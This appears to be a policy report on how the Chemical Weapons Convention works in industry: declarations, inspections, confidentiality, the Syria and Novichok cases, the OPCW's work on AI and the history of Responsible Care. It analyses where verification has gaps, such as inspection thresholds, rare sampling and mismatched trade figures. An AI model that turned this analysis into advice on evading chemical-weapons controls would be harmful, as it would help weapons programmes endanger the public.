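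Companies generally do not have to declare mixtures containing only a little of a scheduled chemical. The NACWC gives the cut-off for Schedule 3 chemicals as 30 per cent. Companies also need to know whether to count production for each unit or for the whole site. British officials count the whole site. The UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants that expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of a chemical. The total of 21 tonnes is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the site does not have to declare it.

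The OCPF category is the broadest, covering any "discrete organic chemical", a term that includes most individual carbon compounds. The NACWC lists the exceptions as pure hydrocarbons, explosives, metal carbonates, and the oxides and sulphides of carbon. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because these elements occur in important warfare agents. Companies evidently find the category hard to apply, since the Secretariat added a flowchart for identifying such chemicals when it revised the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

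### From the company to The Hague

A company that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers exceeds both the 1-tonne declaration threshold and the 10-tonne inspection threshold, because thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2.

A state must declare each year's production at its Schedule 2 plants to the OPCW twice. It declares what it expects the plants to produce by early November, at least 60 days before the year begins, and what they actually produced within 90 days of the year's end. Companies must send their figures to the national authority before those deadlines. If a company decides mid-year on production it had not forecast, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts.

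The declaration gives the site's name, owner and address, and the building that houses the thiodiglycol plant. It states the plant's production capacity and whether the plant makes only this chemical or several. It also lists the tonnes produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year. For domestic sales, the company states whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or someone else, and if possible what the final product was. For direct exports, it names the destination countries. The treaty does not require companies to declare customers' names, prices or the operating conditions of the process.

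The national authority forwards these details and adds national totals for every Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. The OPCW can then compare one state's reported exports with another state's reported imports, which could reveal a foreign sale that a company hid if the importing state declared it.

Other member states may ask the Secretariat for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites. They receive the names and addresses, the plants' main activities and the chemicals involved. Part VII does not entitle them to receive each site's tonnages or production capacity on request.

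Plants in the other categories have to give much less detail. Schedule 3 producers report tonnages in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. OCPFs also report ranges and do not have to name the chemicals they make.

### A routine inspection, hour by hour

The thiodiglycol plant will receive an initial inspection within a year of first declaring its production. The inspectors assess how much risk the site poses, considering the toxicity of its chemicals, its stocks, its capacity, and how easily someone could convert it to making weapons. The Secretariat uses the assessment to decide how often to return, and must choose dates the company cannot predict. Schedule 2 sites in Britain have had an inspection every three to four years on average, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms (UKNA, 2016).

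When the national authority receives notice of a later inspection, the state has one hour to acknowledge it, under the general rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*. In Britain, the UKNA telephones the company immediately. In the United States, the authority must give the owner written notice within six hours if it can, according to the US Code's *Procedures for inspections*. The notice to the state names the site and the inspectors. The state may object to individual inspectors at other times, but it can't remove anyone from the team once this notice has arrived.

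The team usually has two to four members. They land at an airport the state has designated, where officials check their passports, the signed order for the inspection (the mandate) and their equipment. The equipment travels in sealed bags, and the state may exclude anything that does not match the OPCW's approved list. Officials must get the team to the site within 12 hours of landing.

The inspectors could reach the plant gate at nine on Wednesday. The company has never had to declare its manufacturing process, so the inspectors know little about it, and a manager briefs them on the plant's layout, products, safety rules and staff. The briefing can take up to three hours, but the UKNA finds that one is usually enough. The inspectors set up in a room they can lock and seal, and may take a short tour before proposing a plan for the visit.

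If the briefing takes the full three hours, the inspection begins at noon on Wednesday and must end by noon on Sunday unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors could insist on working through the night, but in practice they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. They have to establish that:

- the site holds and makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals
- the declared quantities are right
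- none of the thiodiglycol has gone to a prohibited use

Inspectors start with the buildings. Besides the thiodiglycol plant, they may want to see the control room, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment area and any disused plants. They ask about corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing and the medicines in the first-aid room. Any of these may be normal at a chemical works, but an inspector would want an explanation for protective equipment far beyond what the declared products need.

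The inspectors then check the records, which at a Schedule 2 site means those for the previous three years and the current year to date. They compare the declaration with production logs, invoices, delivery notes, stock counts and waste records, and draw up a mass balance. If the company began the year with 1 tonne of thiodiglycol in stock, made 12 tonnes, sold 9.5 at home and exported 2.5, it should have 1 tonne left. If its records show only 0.4 tonnes, the inspectors will ask where the other 0.6 went. A batch may have failed a quality test and gone to a waste contractor, whose paperwork should confirm it.

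A mass balance depends on honest records, so it would not expose a company that kept a second production run, including the raw materials, out of its books. Inspectors would have to notice signs of it elsewhere on the site. Sampling gives them an independent check, but they use it only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites, and it usually adds two people to the team. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep duplicates. The inspectors analyse the samples on site where possible, with their own equipment. If samples have to leave the site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse them. The condition that the US Senate attached in 1997 prevents this for samples taken in the United States.

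By noon on Monday, a week after the notice arrived, the inspectors must discuss their preliminary findings with the company and the national authority and give them a written copy. The company can point out mistakes or commercially sensitive passages in the draft. The team leader signs the findings, and the state's representative countersigns to show that the state has taken note of them. In Britain, officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking only papers the company has agreed to release.

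The final report is due within ten days of the inspection, although the UKNA says that it usually arrives within two weeks. Small errors are common, such as an outdated company name or the wrong number of plants, and the company normally corrects them in its next declaration. The OPCW has two labels for more serious problems:

- An "issue requiring further attention" covers matters such as an undeclared plant or badly wrong production figures. The company may have to correct and resubmit earlier declarations.
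- An "uncertainty" means that the inspectors could not confirm that the site was complying, for example because records were missing or the company kept them out of a building.

Uncertainties are very rare. They embarrass the state because they suggest to every other member that it may be breaking the treaty. The Director-General asks the state for an explanation, and must inform the Executive Council if the doubt remains. An uncertainty is not a finding that anyone made a weapon, and a badly run plant that has lost its sales records could receive one.

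### What a company can refuse

Part II of the annex gives inspectors a right to "unimpeded access" and lets them choose what to examine, but the rules for each category take precedence and are often narrower. At a Schedule 2 site, the state must provide access to records as appropriate. At a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, inspectors see records only if they and the state agree that this would help. The state must also consent before samples from those sites go to an outside laboratory. If something puzzling turns up elsewhere on the site, the two sides must agree on how much the inspectors may see.

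Some limits apply to inspections at every plant. Inspectors may not operate the equipment. They may ask for photographs, but a representative of the state or the plant takes them, and each side keeps a copy. They may interview employees in the presence of a government representative, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, he or she submits the question to the state in writing, and the inspectors can note in their report any refusal to answer.

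These rights belong to the state, and a company can refuse only what its own government allows it to refuse. No member state may refuse a routine inspection or sampling outright. The UKNA tells British companies that inspectors will need to see all the records behind a declaration, even at OCPFs, where the treaty makes access to records subject to agreement. A British company can be prosecuted for keeping inadequate records or for giving inspectors too little access.

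### How the rules protect secrets

The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). A state can designate any information it provides as confidential. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if a leak could do damage, and must consider possible harm to commercial firms under the OPCW's policy on confidentiality (2017). The policy also prohibits states from using confidentiality to hide a violation. Inside the Secretariat, only staff who need the information for their work may see it. Plans and photographs needed only for inspections of one plant can be kept locked up at that plant.

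A company can also use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Staff can remove papers from offices, log off computers, cover equipment or displays, and black out parts of documents. If a site has many sensitive rooms or filing cabinets, the inspectors may agree to choose a few at random, so that the company reveals only a sample but cannot control which ones. In a challenge inspection, the state can restrict chemical analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the results do not reveal the composition of a commercial product.

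The state must still show that the site is complying. In a challenge inspection, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The UKNA advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads them to ask more questions.

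Sites that receive repeated visits can settle many of these points in advance. After the initial inspection of a Schedule 2 site, the state and the OPCW have 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, unless both think they don't need one. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, how they may take samples and consult records, and where confidential papers will be kept. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have one only if the state requests it. For Schedule 1 facilities, the FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part III* sets out how to plan facility agreements and provides for closer supervision through continuous monitoring with instruments installed on site.

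OPCW staff must not disclose confidential information, even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to the treaty. If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and can discipline the person responsible and, in a serious case, lift their immunity from prosecution. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime. But the Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process to a competitor this way would have no claim against the organisation, even if the culprit were punished.

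### Smaller quantities, and a methanol plant

If the thiodiglycol company had always made 6 tonnes a year instead of 12, it would still have to declare its plant, but the plant would be below the threshold for routine inspection. If the company cut its output from 12 tonnes to 6, the site would stay open to these inspections for three calendar years after its last 12-tonne year.

At 800 kilograms a year, the plant would not have to be declared if it had stayed at or below 1 tonne for the previous three years and expected to do so in the following year. The bans on weapons and on sales to countries outside the treaty would still apply, because they do not depend on the thresholds. The thresholds spare small users and producers a good deal of paperwork, but they also leave plants with up to 10 tonnes a year of a mustard gas precursor outside routine inspection.

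A plant making a million tonnes of methanol a year has lighter duties than the one making 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Methanol is on none of the Schedules and contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. It contains oxygen, so it is not a hydrocarbon, and the plant counts as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Its owner declares the site's name, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production of "above 10,000 tonnes". The owner does not have to give a forecast for the coming year or say where the methanol went.

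If inspectors visited, they would give five days' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours. They would check the declared details and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but would not have to trace the methanol from production to sale. The difference makes sense because 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol could go straight into a weapons programme, while the concern with an OCPF is mainly what else its equipment could make.

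The Secretariat picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs at random, with odds weighted to spread inspections fairly across the world and to reflect what it knows about each site. For OCPFs, the treaty also provides for weighting based on proposals from member states. Each year, a country has to accept at most three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites of these two kinds it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight inspections. The maximum of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so the largest chemical industries receive proportionally the fewest visits. India, for example, has declared more than 500 OCPFs in most of the years for which the NACWC gives figures. In a country with 600 sites, each would be inspected once in 30 years on average, even if the OPCW used the full allowance and every site had the same chance of selection.

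### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only what states have declared. If one member state suspects another of a violation, it can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, including a military base or an undeclared factory. The requesting state must name the site, say which part of the treaty it thinks the other is breaking, and supply the information behind its suspicion. Nobody from either country may serve on the inspection team.

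The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, it can then dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected. It has up to 36 hours after the landing to bring the team to the site and 72 more to negotiate the boundary there, so the inspectors may wait 108 hours to enter. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a state could delay entry until five days after it learned which site was involved, which is as long as the notice for a routine visit to a methanol plant.

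Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, which limits how long it could empty the site unobserved. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the boundary. They may then search departing vehicles under managed access and take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the boundary, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Access is faster at declared Schedule 1, 2 and 3 facilities, where the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arriving in the country and can enter after a briefing of up to three hours. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) do not count as declared facilities for this purpose.

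Once inside, the team has up to 84 hours. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on searches and property, and can use managed access to protect national security. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. In the United States, the company has four hours to consent to the inspection, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). If it does not consent, the government needs a warrant.

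The state that requested the inspection may send an observer, if the inspected state agrees. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors and contact their own embassy throughout the inspection. American companies have some reason to be wary, because the treaty's confidentiality rules do not bind the observer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). But Bureau officials, who escort inspectors at US commercial sites, can keep the observer out of all or part of a site.

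According to the UKNA, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though Britain and several others have rehearsed them with the OPCW.

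## What have inspections and cooperation with the OPCW achieved since 1997?

Inspections of chemical plants have become routine. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had completed 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. They have found many mistakes in declarations, but nobody has publicly reported that a routine inspection of a commercial plant uncovered a weapons programme. The gravest violations since 1997 took place largely outside declared industry, and governments and the OPCW learned of them from casualties, intelligence and former officials.

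### Sites, visits and money

By the end of 2024, member states had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were above the thresholds for inspection (OPCW, 2025). Eighty countries had at least one site open to inspection. More than four-fifths of the sites were OCPFs, the plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. Inspectors made 200 visits in 2024 and 200 in 2025, when they went to 39 countries.

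| Category | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 | Visits in 2024 | Visits in 2025 | Average years between visits at the 2024 pace | Inspector-days per visit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 32 | 8 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 200 | 25 | 11 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and rose to 200 by 2024. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Britain wants to restore the 241 level, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But in March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not manage even the 210 planned for that year, because of worsening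 security, rising travel costs and restrictions on its operations in several member states.

Industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, roughly what ten people work in a year. That is little work for a worldwide system, but the Secretariat still has to economise. In 2024 it arranged 54 trips on which a team inspected more than one site, sometimes in two countries. In 2025 some members paid their contributions late, and the organisation had to draw €3 million from its reserves. The inspectorate is small. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors attended at least one training course.

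### What the inspectors find

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended in an "uncertainty", the label for a site whose compliance the inspectors could not confirm. Inspectors found an issue requiring further attention in 11 inspections, and in 108 they recommended that the state supply further information in its declarations. They also visited three OCPFs that did not qualify for inspection but had been declared incorrectly. The OPCW publishes these totals without naming the sites or the countries.

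On this evidence, routine inspection works mainly as quality control for declarations. This has some value because the Secretariat relies on declarations to choose sites and to compare one country's trade with another's. However, 26 of the 102 states that reported on their past year's activities in 2024 missed the deadline.

The absence of uncertainties is weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors rarely take samples. They sampled at six plants in 2024, one in 2023 and none in 2021 or 2022. In 2015 and 2016, the years with the most sampling in the past decade, they sampled at only 11 plants out of 241. Everywhere else they relied on what they could see and on the company's records, which a dishonest company could falsify.

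### The burden that opponents predicted

During the 1997 Senate debate, critics said the treaty would affect 8,000 American companies. At the end of 2024, countries had declared 5,502 facilities worldwide. The comparison is rough because one company may own several facilities, but this makes the critics' figure even less plausible. The White House estimate of about 2,000 companies, most with very little to report, was at least plausible.

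Inspections have also been few relative to the size of the industry. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. That is fewer than 19 a year across one of the world's largest chemical industries. The typical OCPF can expect one inspection in a generation, lasting no more than 24 hours.

The burden of a visit on the company is harder to measure. Inspector-days measure only the OPCW's effort, and a plant's staff may work far longer than the inspectors, as they did in the French trial of 1989. Much of the staff's time in that trial went on negotiations and preparations that a company would not have to repeat at a later visit. Still, a firm with a Schedule 2 plant may be inspected about every five years and must keep records for the inspectors in between, which is a real but predictable burden.

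The other forecast was that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. No company has publicly complained of losing one to an OPCW inspection. A company might not notice a theft, or might keep quiet about it. But after almost 5,000 inspections, a serious pattern of leaks would probably have turned industry against the system, and the trade associations still support it.

Hackers may now be a greater danger to these secrets than inspectors are. The OPCW has to protect companies' declarations, and in the five months to March 2026 it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. It warned that a successful campaign of that kind could give attackers full control of its information systems or access to confidential data.

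Because the OPCW keeps some information confidential, outsiders have to take a good deal on trust, as Greco had feared in 1991. Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons under the treaty, and the OPCW still refers to one of them only as "a State Party" because that government asked it to treat the name as highly protected information.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were supposed to cover what routine inspections could not. Walker (2024), who worked on the treaty for the British Foreign Office for 35 years, explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the negotiators could not practically or politically bring every conceivably relevant site under routine inspection, so they added a procedure for any facility that aroused suspicion. The procedure is strong on paper, since only a three-quarters majority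 of the Executive Council can block a request.

By October 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have repeatedly and publicly accused other states of cheating. Britain, for example, has accused Russia of using nerve agents on British soil.

A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The suspected state can delay entry for days, and if the inspectors then find nothing, it can claim to have been cleared. It may also retaliate with a request of its own. Members also have less confrontational options, such as consulting each other under the treaty, as several have done over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, or asking the Secretariat for technical help on their own territory, as Ukraine has done.

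The OPCW rehearses challenge inspections and trains its staff to negotiate access, take samples and interview witnesses. Rehearsals maintain these skills, but they cannot show whether a hostile government would admit inspectors, or whether the Council would support the inspectors if the government refused. The longer members go without using the procedure, the more provocative the first request will seem. Chemical companies have never faced the short-notice searches that American critics objected to on Fourth Amendment grounds.

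### Syria, Novichok and chlorine

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared agents. This was a large achievement but had little to do with inspecting industry. Dealing with what Syria had left out of its declaration was harder. Since 2014 the Secretariat has raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 were still open in March 2026. Under questioning, the Assad government amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to another production plant, four more research facilities, six more warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

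Inspectors also had special rights, including access to every room, at two sites of Syria's military research centre. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical in samples from one of the sites, in Barzah. Six years later, after eight more rounds of inspections, Syria had still not given them the technical information they needed to close the matter.

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let OPCW teams visit sites, interview experts from the old chemical weapons programme and copy its documents. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but a senior official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 the teams found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's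 *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

Inspections can go wrong even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the authorities to leave them in place and sent a team in January 2026, once it was safe to travel, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later, they said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The team visited the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from them.

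Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union, came to light when people were poisoned with them. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeats Britain's position that Russia was responsible for the 2018 attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and for poisoning Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both. A small laboratory could make enough of such an agent for an assassination, and a system built around tonnes of industrial chemicals has almost no chance of detecting it. After the attacks, the OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed what the poison was. In 2019 the member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the treaty's lists of chemicals.

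The industrial rules do not cover chlorine. It is on none of the Schedules, and because it contains no carbon, a plant that makes only chlorine does not count as an OCPF. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year for plastics, water treatment and other uses. Governments could add it to Schedule 3, but inspectors checking a producer's annual tonnage would be unlikely to notice two missing cylinders, and an army could take them from a waterworks instead. The general ban on using chemicals as weapons still covers chlorine, but to enforce it, investigators have to work from the scene of an attack.

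The tear gas CS presents a similar difficulty. The OPCW has confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained it. Police may lawfully hold CS, and 137 members have declared that they possess riot control agents, so the violation lies entirely in how soldiers use it.

### Deterrence, and how to test it

Supporters of routine inspection can reasonably reply that Syria hid its weapons in military facilities because inspectors watch declared industry. A state that cannot use its commercial plants has to build or buy secret ones, which costs more and leaves more traces. The OPCW's yearly reports of late forms, wrong tonnages and no weapons are what we would expect if inspections deterred states from using commercial plants.

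But a system that deterred nobody could report the same thing if few owners of declared plants wanted to make weapons in the first place. The odds of inspection help a little in judging whether the system deters violations. At the 2024 pace, and if all OCPFs were equally likely to be inspected, each would have a 3 per cent chance of inspection in one year and about a 27 per cent chance over ten. For a Schedule 2 plant, the ten-year figure would be more than 80 per cent. Deterrence is therefore much more credible for Schedule 2 plants than for OCPFs, though inspectors might still miss a violation at either.

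Two comparisons could provide better evidence. The Secretariat selects OCPFs by a weighted lottery, so it could compare later declarations from plants it inspected with those from similar plants it did not. Inspections also collapsed during the pandemic, and if visits keep companies careful, errors should have grown during that gap. Both comparisons would test whether inspections make declarations more accurate, which is easier to achieve than changing governments' intentions.

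A sharper test would check whether an unusual number of facilities report output just under the threshold for inspection, which would suggest that some companies are adjusting their production, or their figures, to keep inspectors away. About half of the 457 declared Schedule 2 facilities are below the threshold, but that may only reflect how many small producers there are. Governments could also plant diversions for inspectors to find, as in the French trial, but on a larger scale.

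The most direct evidence on whether inspections deter cheating may be in the more than 100,000 pages Syria has given the OPCW on its old chemical weapons programme. The case for deterrence will be stronger if the files show that Assad's officials steered purchases away from inspected companies, and weaker if they show that the officials never considered the inspections. One government's files would not settle whether inspections deter other governments, but they would give the first inside view of how a member that cheated on this scale regarded the system.

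### American exemptions

The United States weakened the treaty's rules for itself soon after ratifying it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 wrote into law the Senate's condition that samples must not leave the country. It also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the treaty doesn't give any member.

The exemptions have probably made little difference in daily practice. No president has publicly used the power to refuse an inspection, and inspectors take so few samples anywhere that the ban on exporting them seldom matters. But the ban would matter in a serious dispute. If a test at an American plant gave a suspicious result, American laboratories would have to confirm it, and other governments might not believe them.

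Congress was also slow to pass the act implementing the treaty. It did so in October 1998, a year and a half after the treaty came into force, and the regulations for companies followed only at the end of 1999. In the meantime, inspectors were visiting plants in Europe and Japan but not ordinary American plants, which gave American companies' competitors cause to complain of uneven treatment.

### Which plants to inspect

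Members have argued for years about how to choose which of the more than 4,000 OCPFs to inspect. They never agreed on how their own proposals should affect the lottery, and since 2008 the Secretariat has used an interim method based only on geographical balance and what it knows about each site. Western governments have generally wanted more attention to OCPFs, because some have flexible equipment that could switch to making warfare agents. China, India and other developing countries have replied that the treaty ranks chemicals by risk and that scheduled chemicals should come first. In 2024, members were still discussing how well the selection method works.

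Both sides have a point, and the declarations make it hard to satisfy either. Owners of OCPFs do not have to name their products, so the Secretariat may have little idea whether a site is a huge methanol works, which would be hard to convert to weapons production, or a small plant that makes a different compound every month. With more information, the Secretariat could better choose which sites to inspect, but companies would have to report more about plants that are mostly harmless.

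Industry still wants inspections to burden competitors evenly, as it did during the negotiations. That favours a selection method that gives plants similar odds of inspection in every country, but it gives the OPCW no basis for weighing the risk of one plant against another. A method that concentrated on flexible plants would put the greatest burden on the speciality manufacturers that own them. For large complexes that have both a Schedule 3 plant and an OCPF, the Secretariat now treats a site inspected under either heading as already inspected in both draws, which should reduce how often it is selected.

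### The partnership with industry

The OPCW and the ICCA work together mainly through their Joint Steering Committee and Chemical Industry Coordination Group. Mensink (2017), in *Statement Marco Mensink*, dates both bodies to 2014, after an exchange of letters, though the group is usually dated to 2015. Mensink, who was speaking for the ICCA at the OPCW's annual conference, said they had "proven their value as coordinating tools". His examples are mostly workshops, anniversary events and meetings, which are evidence of regular contact but don't show that the cooperation has made weapons harder to build.

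Mensink also praised the OPCW for having developed "from an auditor and regulator to a partner", though not everyone would want an inspectorate to be a partner of the industry it inspects. The OPCW's legal powers over declared sites have not shrunk, and inspectors who understand plants and get straight answers from managers can do a better job. But the industry also had its own interests in the partnership, which Mensink said helped the ICCA introduce Responsible Care in more countries, including in Africa. The ICCA also advised the OPCW not to duplicate other organisations' work on chemical safety, which would have kept its remit fairly narrow.

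The chemical industry's most tangible help has been access to plants. Companies have let OPCW inspectors train at working sites to learn what normal production looks like. They also host trainees from the Associate Programme, a course for chemists and engineers that the OPCW runs mainly for developing countries. In 2017, 18 plants in 15 countries each hosted participants for three weeks, with an emphasis on safety. The programme ran for the 26th time in the summer of 2025. Participants presumably learn something useful, but we can't tell from the number of host plants whether they later made factories safer or strengthened their national authorities.

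The measurable result on mismatched trade data is poor. In the declarations for 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold. In 567 of them, or 70 per cent, the exporting and importing countries' figures did not match. Eighty-nine countries were involved. The ICCA and the OPCW were already holding meetings on the subject in 2017.

Most of these gaps probably have ordinary explanations. For instance, a cargo that leaves in December may arrive in January, or two customs services may treat the same mixture differently. Declarations can match well when shipments are few and closely watched. For 2023, both sides had declared 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 shipments. But the many mismatches among the larger shipments would help a smuggler, because one more discrepancy among 567 would attract little attention.

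A group of practitioners from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015, with the OPCW's support, to reach individual chemists. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their knowledge to benefit people and the environment, teach students and colleagues about misuse, and protect materials and equipment from theft. Supervisors should make sure that their staff do not use chemicals for harmful purposes. Universities, companies and professional societies can use the guidelines as a model for their own codes. The guidelines have no penalties or inspectors, and nobody has shown that they have changed what chemists do.

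### The OPCW and artificial intelligence

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed AI since the 2010s, and the organisation has treated it as a separate subject since 2024. That year it held an expert meeting in The Hague in April and a conference with Morocco in October, which drew 190 participants from 46 member states. A working group of 15 people from academia, the chemical and technology industries and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board studied AI during 2025. The OPCW published the group's conclusions in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains 16 recommendations.

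The group worries most that AI may reduce the skill needed to make a toxic chemical. Retrosynthesis software starts from a target molecule and works backwards to ingredients and reaction steps. Legitimate chemists use it to find cheaper or cleaner routes, but someone else could use it to find a way to make a nerve agent without controlled precursors. Automated laboratories, which users can sometimes operate remotely, also depend less on a chemist's practical experience. As a result, the signs investigators traditionally look for may become less reliable.

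In response, the group wants the Secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer such software, with special attention to products that anyone can use without verification. The Secretariat would tell these companies about the treaty and encourage them to control misuse. It would also draw up warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. These measures rely on persuasion, because the treaty gives the OPCW no power to inspect a software company or demand its users' queries.

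The group also sees uses for AI in verification. It recommends a system that would digitise and translate old and new declarations, extract the data and pass every record to a human expert for approval. Software could then search for anomalies that people miss. But the trade data already contain discrepancies for 70 per cent of the larger transfers, so a program that flags inconsistencies would probably flag mostly paperwork problems. The OPCW also needs to improve its ordinary computing systems first. At the end of 2024, the modernisation of its industry database was about 40 per cent complete, and the OPCW had paused work on a new analytics platform because of other priorities.

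Another recommendation is for the Secretariat to explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and look for new ways to make those agents, particularly from unscheduled ingredients. This could help members update the Schedules before someone exploits a gap. The results would also be useful to anyone trying to make chemical weapons, so the OPCW would have to guard them at least as carefully as it guards companies' secrets.

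When the Director-General presented the report in March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted it. Member states received it warmly. Germany welcomed the report and a new post for an AI adviser (Korczynski, 2026), and the European Union (2026) asked for outside experts and civil society to be involved in the follow-up. In practice, the OPCW has so far introduced an AI-supported platform, launched in 2025, that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technology its inspectors might use.

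## Does Responsible Care change how companies behave?

The chemical industry was trying to regulate its own safety and pollution through Responsible Care years before OPCW inspections began. In the programme's first decade in the United States, its members did not cut toxic pollution faster than comparable chemical companies, and may have cut it more slowly. The programme seems to have limited how much one company's accident hurt other companies' share prices. These findings predate 2002, when the American association began to require outside certification.

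### Distrust, then Bhopal

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the whole chemical industry, so Dow's own good conduct did little for its reputation among them. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the programme to the realisation that even a large company could not repair its reputation alone.

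The chemical industry's reputation was getting worse. A factory accident at Seveso in Italy and chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State had attracted wide publicity, and the Canadian government was reviewing its law on toxic substances. Companies feared rules as numerous as those in the United States. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a one-page policy statement on Responsible Care. Signing was optional, and a dozen members signed in 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might use the statement as the standard of proper care.

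On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000 and calls the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. It also affected companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Insurers, for example, became reluctant to cover any business involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. Union Carbide's chairman called Bhopal an issue for the industry rather than for his company. This view suited his company, but executives at competitors such as Dow also concluded that another company's accident could hurt them however well they ran their own plants.

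The idea of Responsible Care predated Bhopal, but the disaster led the Canadian association to make commitment to the previously optional statement a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues date this change to 1984, although the programme's launch is usually put at 1985. The CMA followed in October 1989. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent, according to CMA figures cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

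By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of Responsible Care, but the versions differed widely. In many countries a company could belong to the national association without taking part, and many programmes in developing countries had no audits.

### What members promise, and who checks

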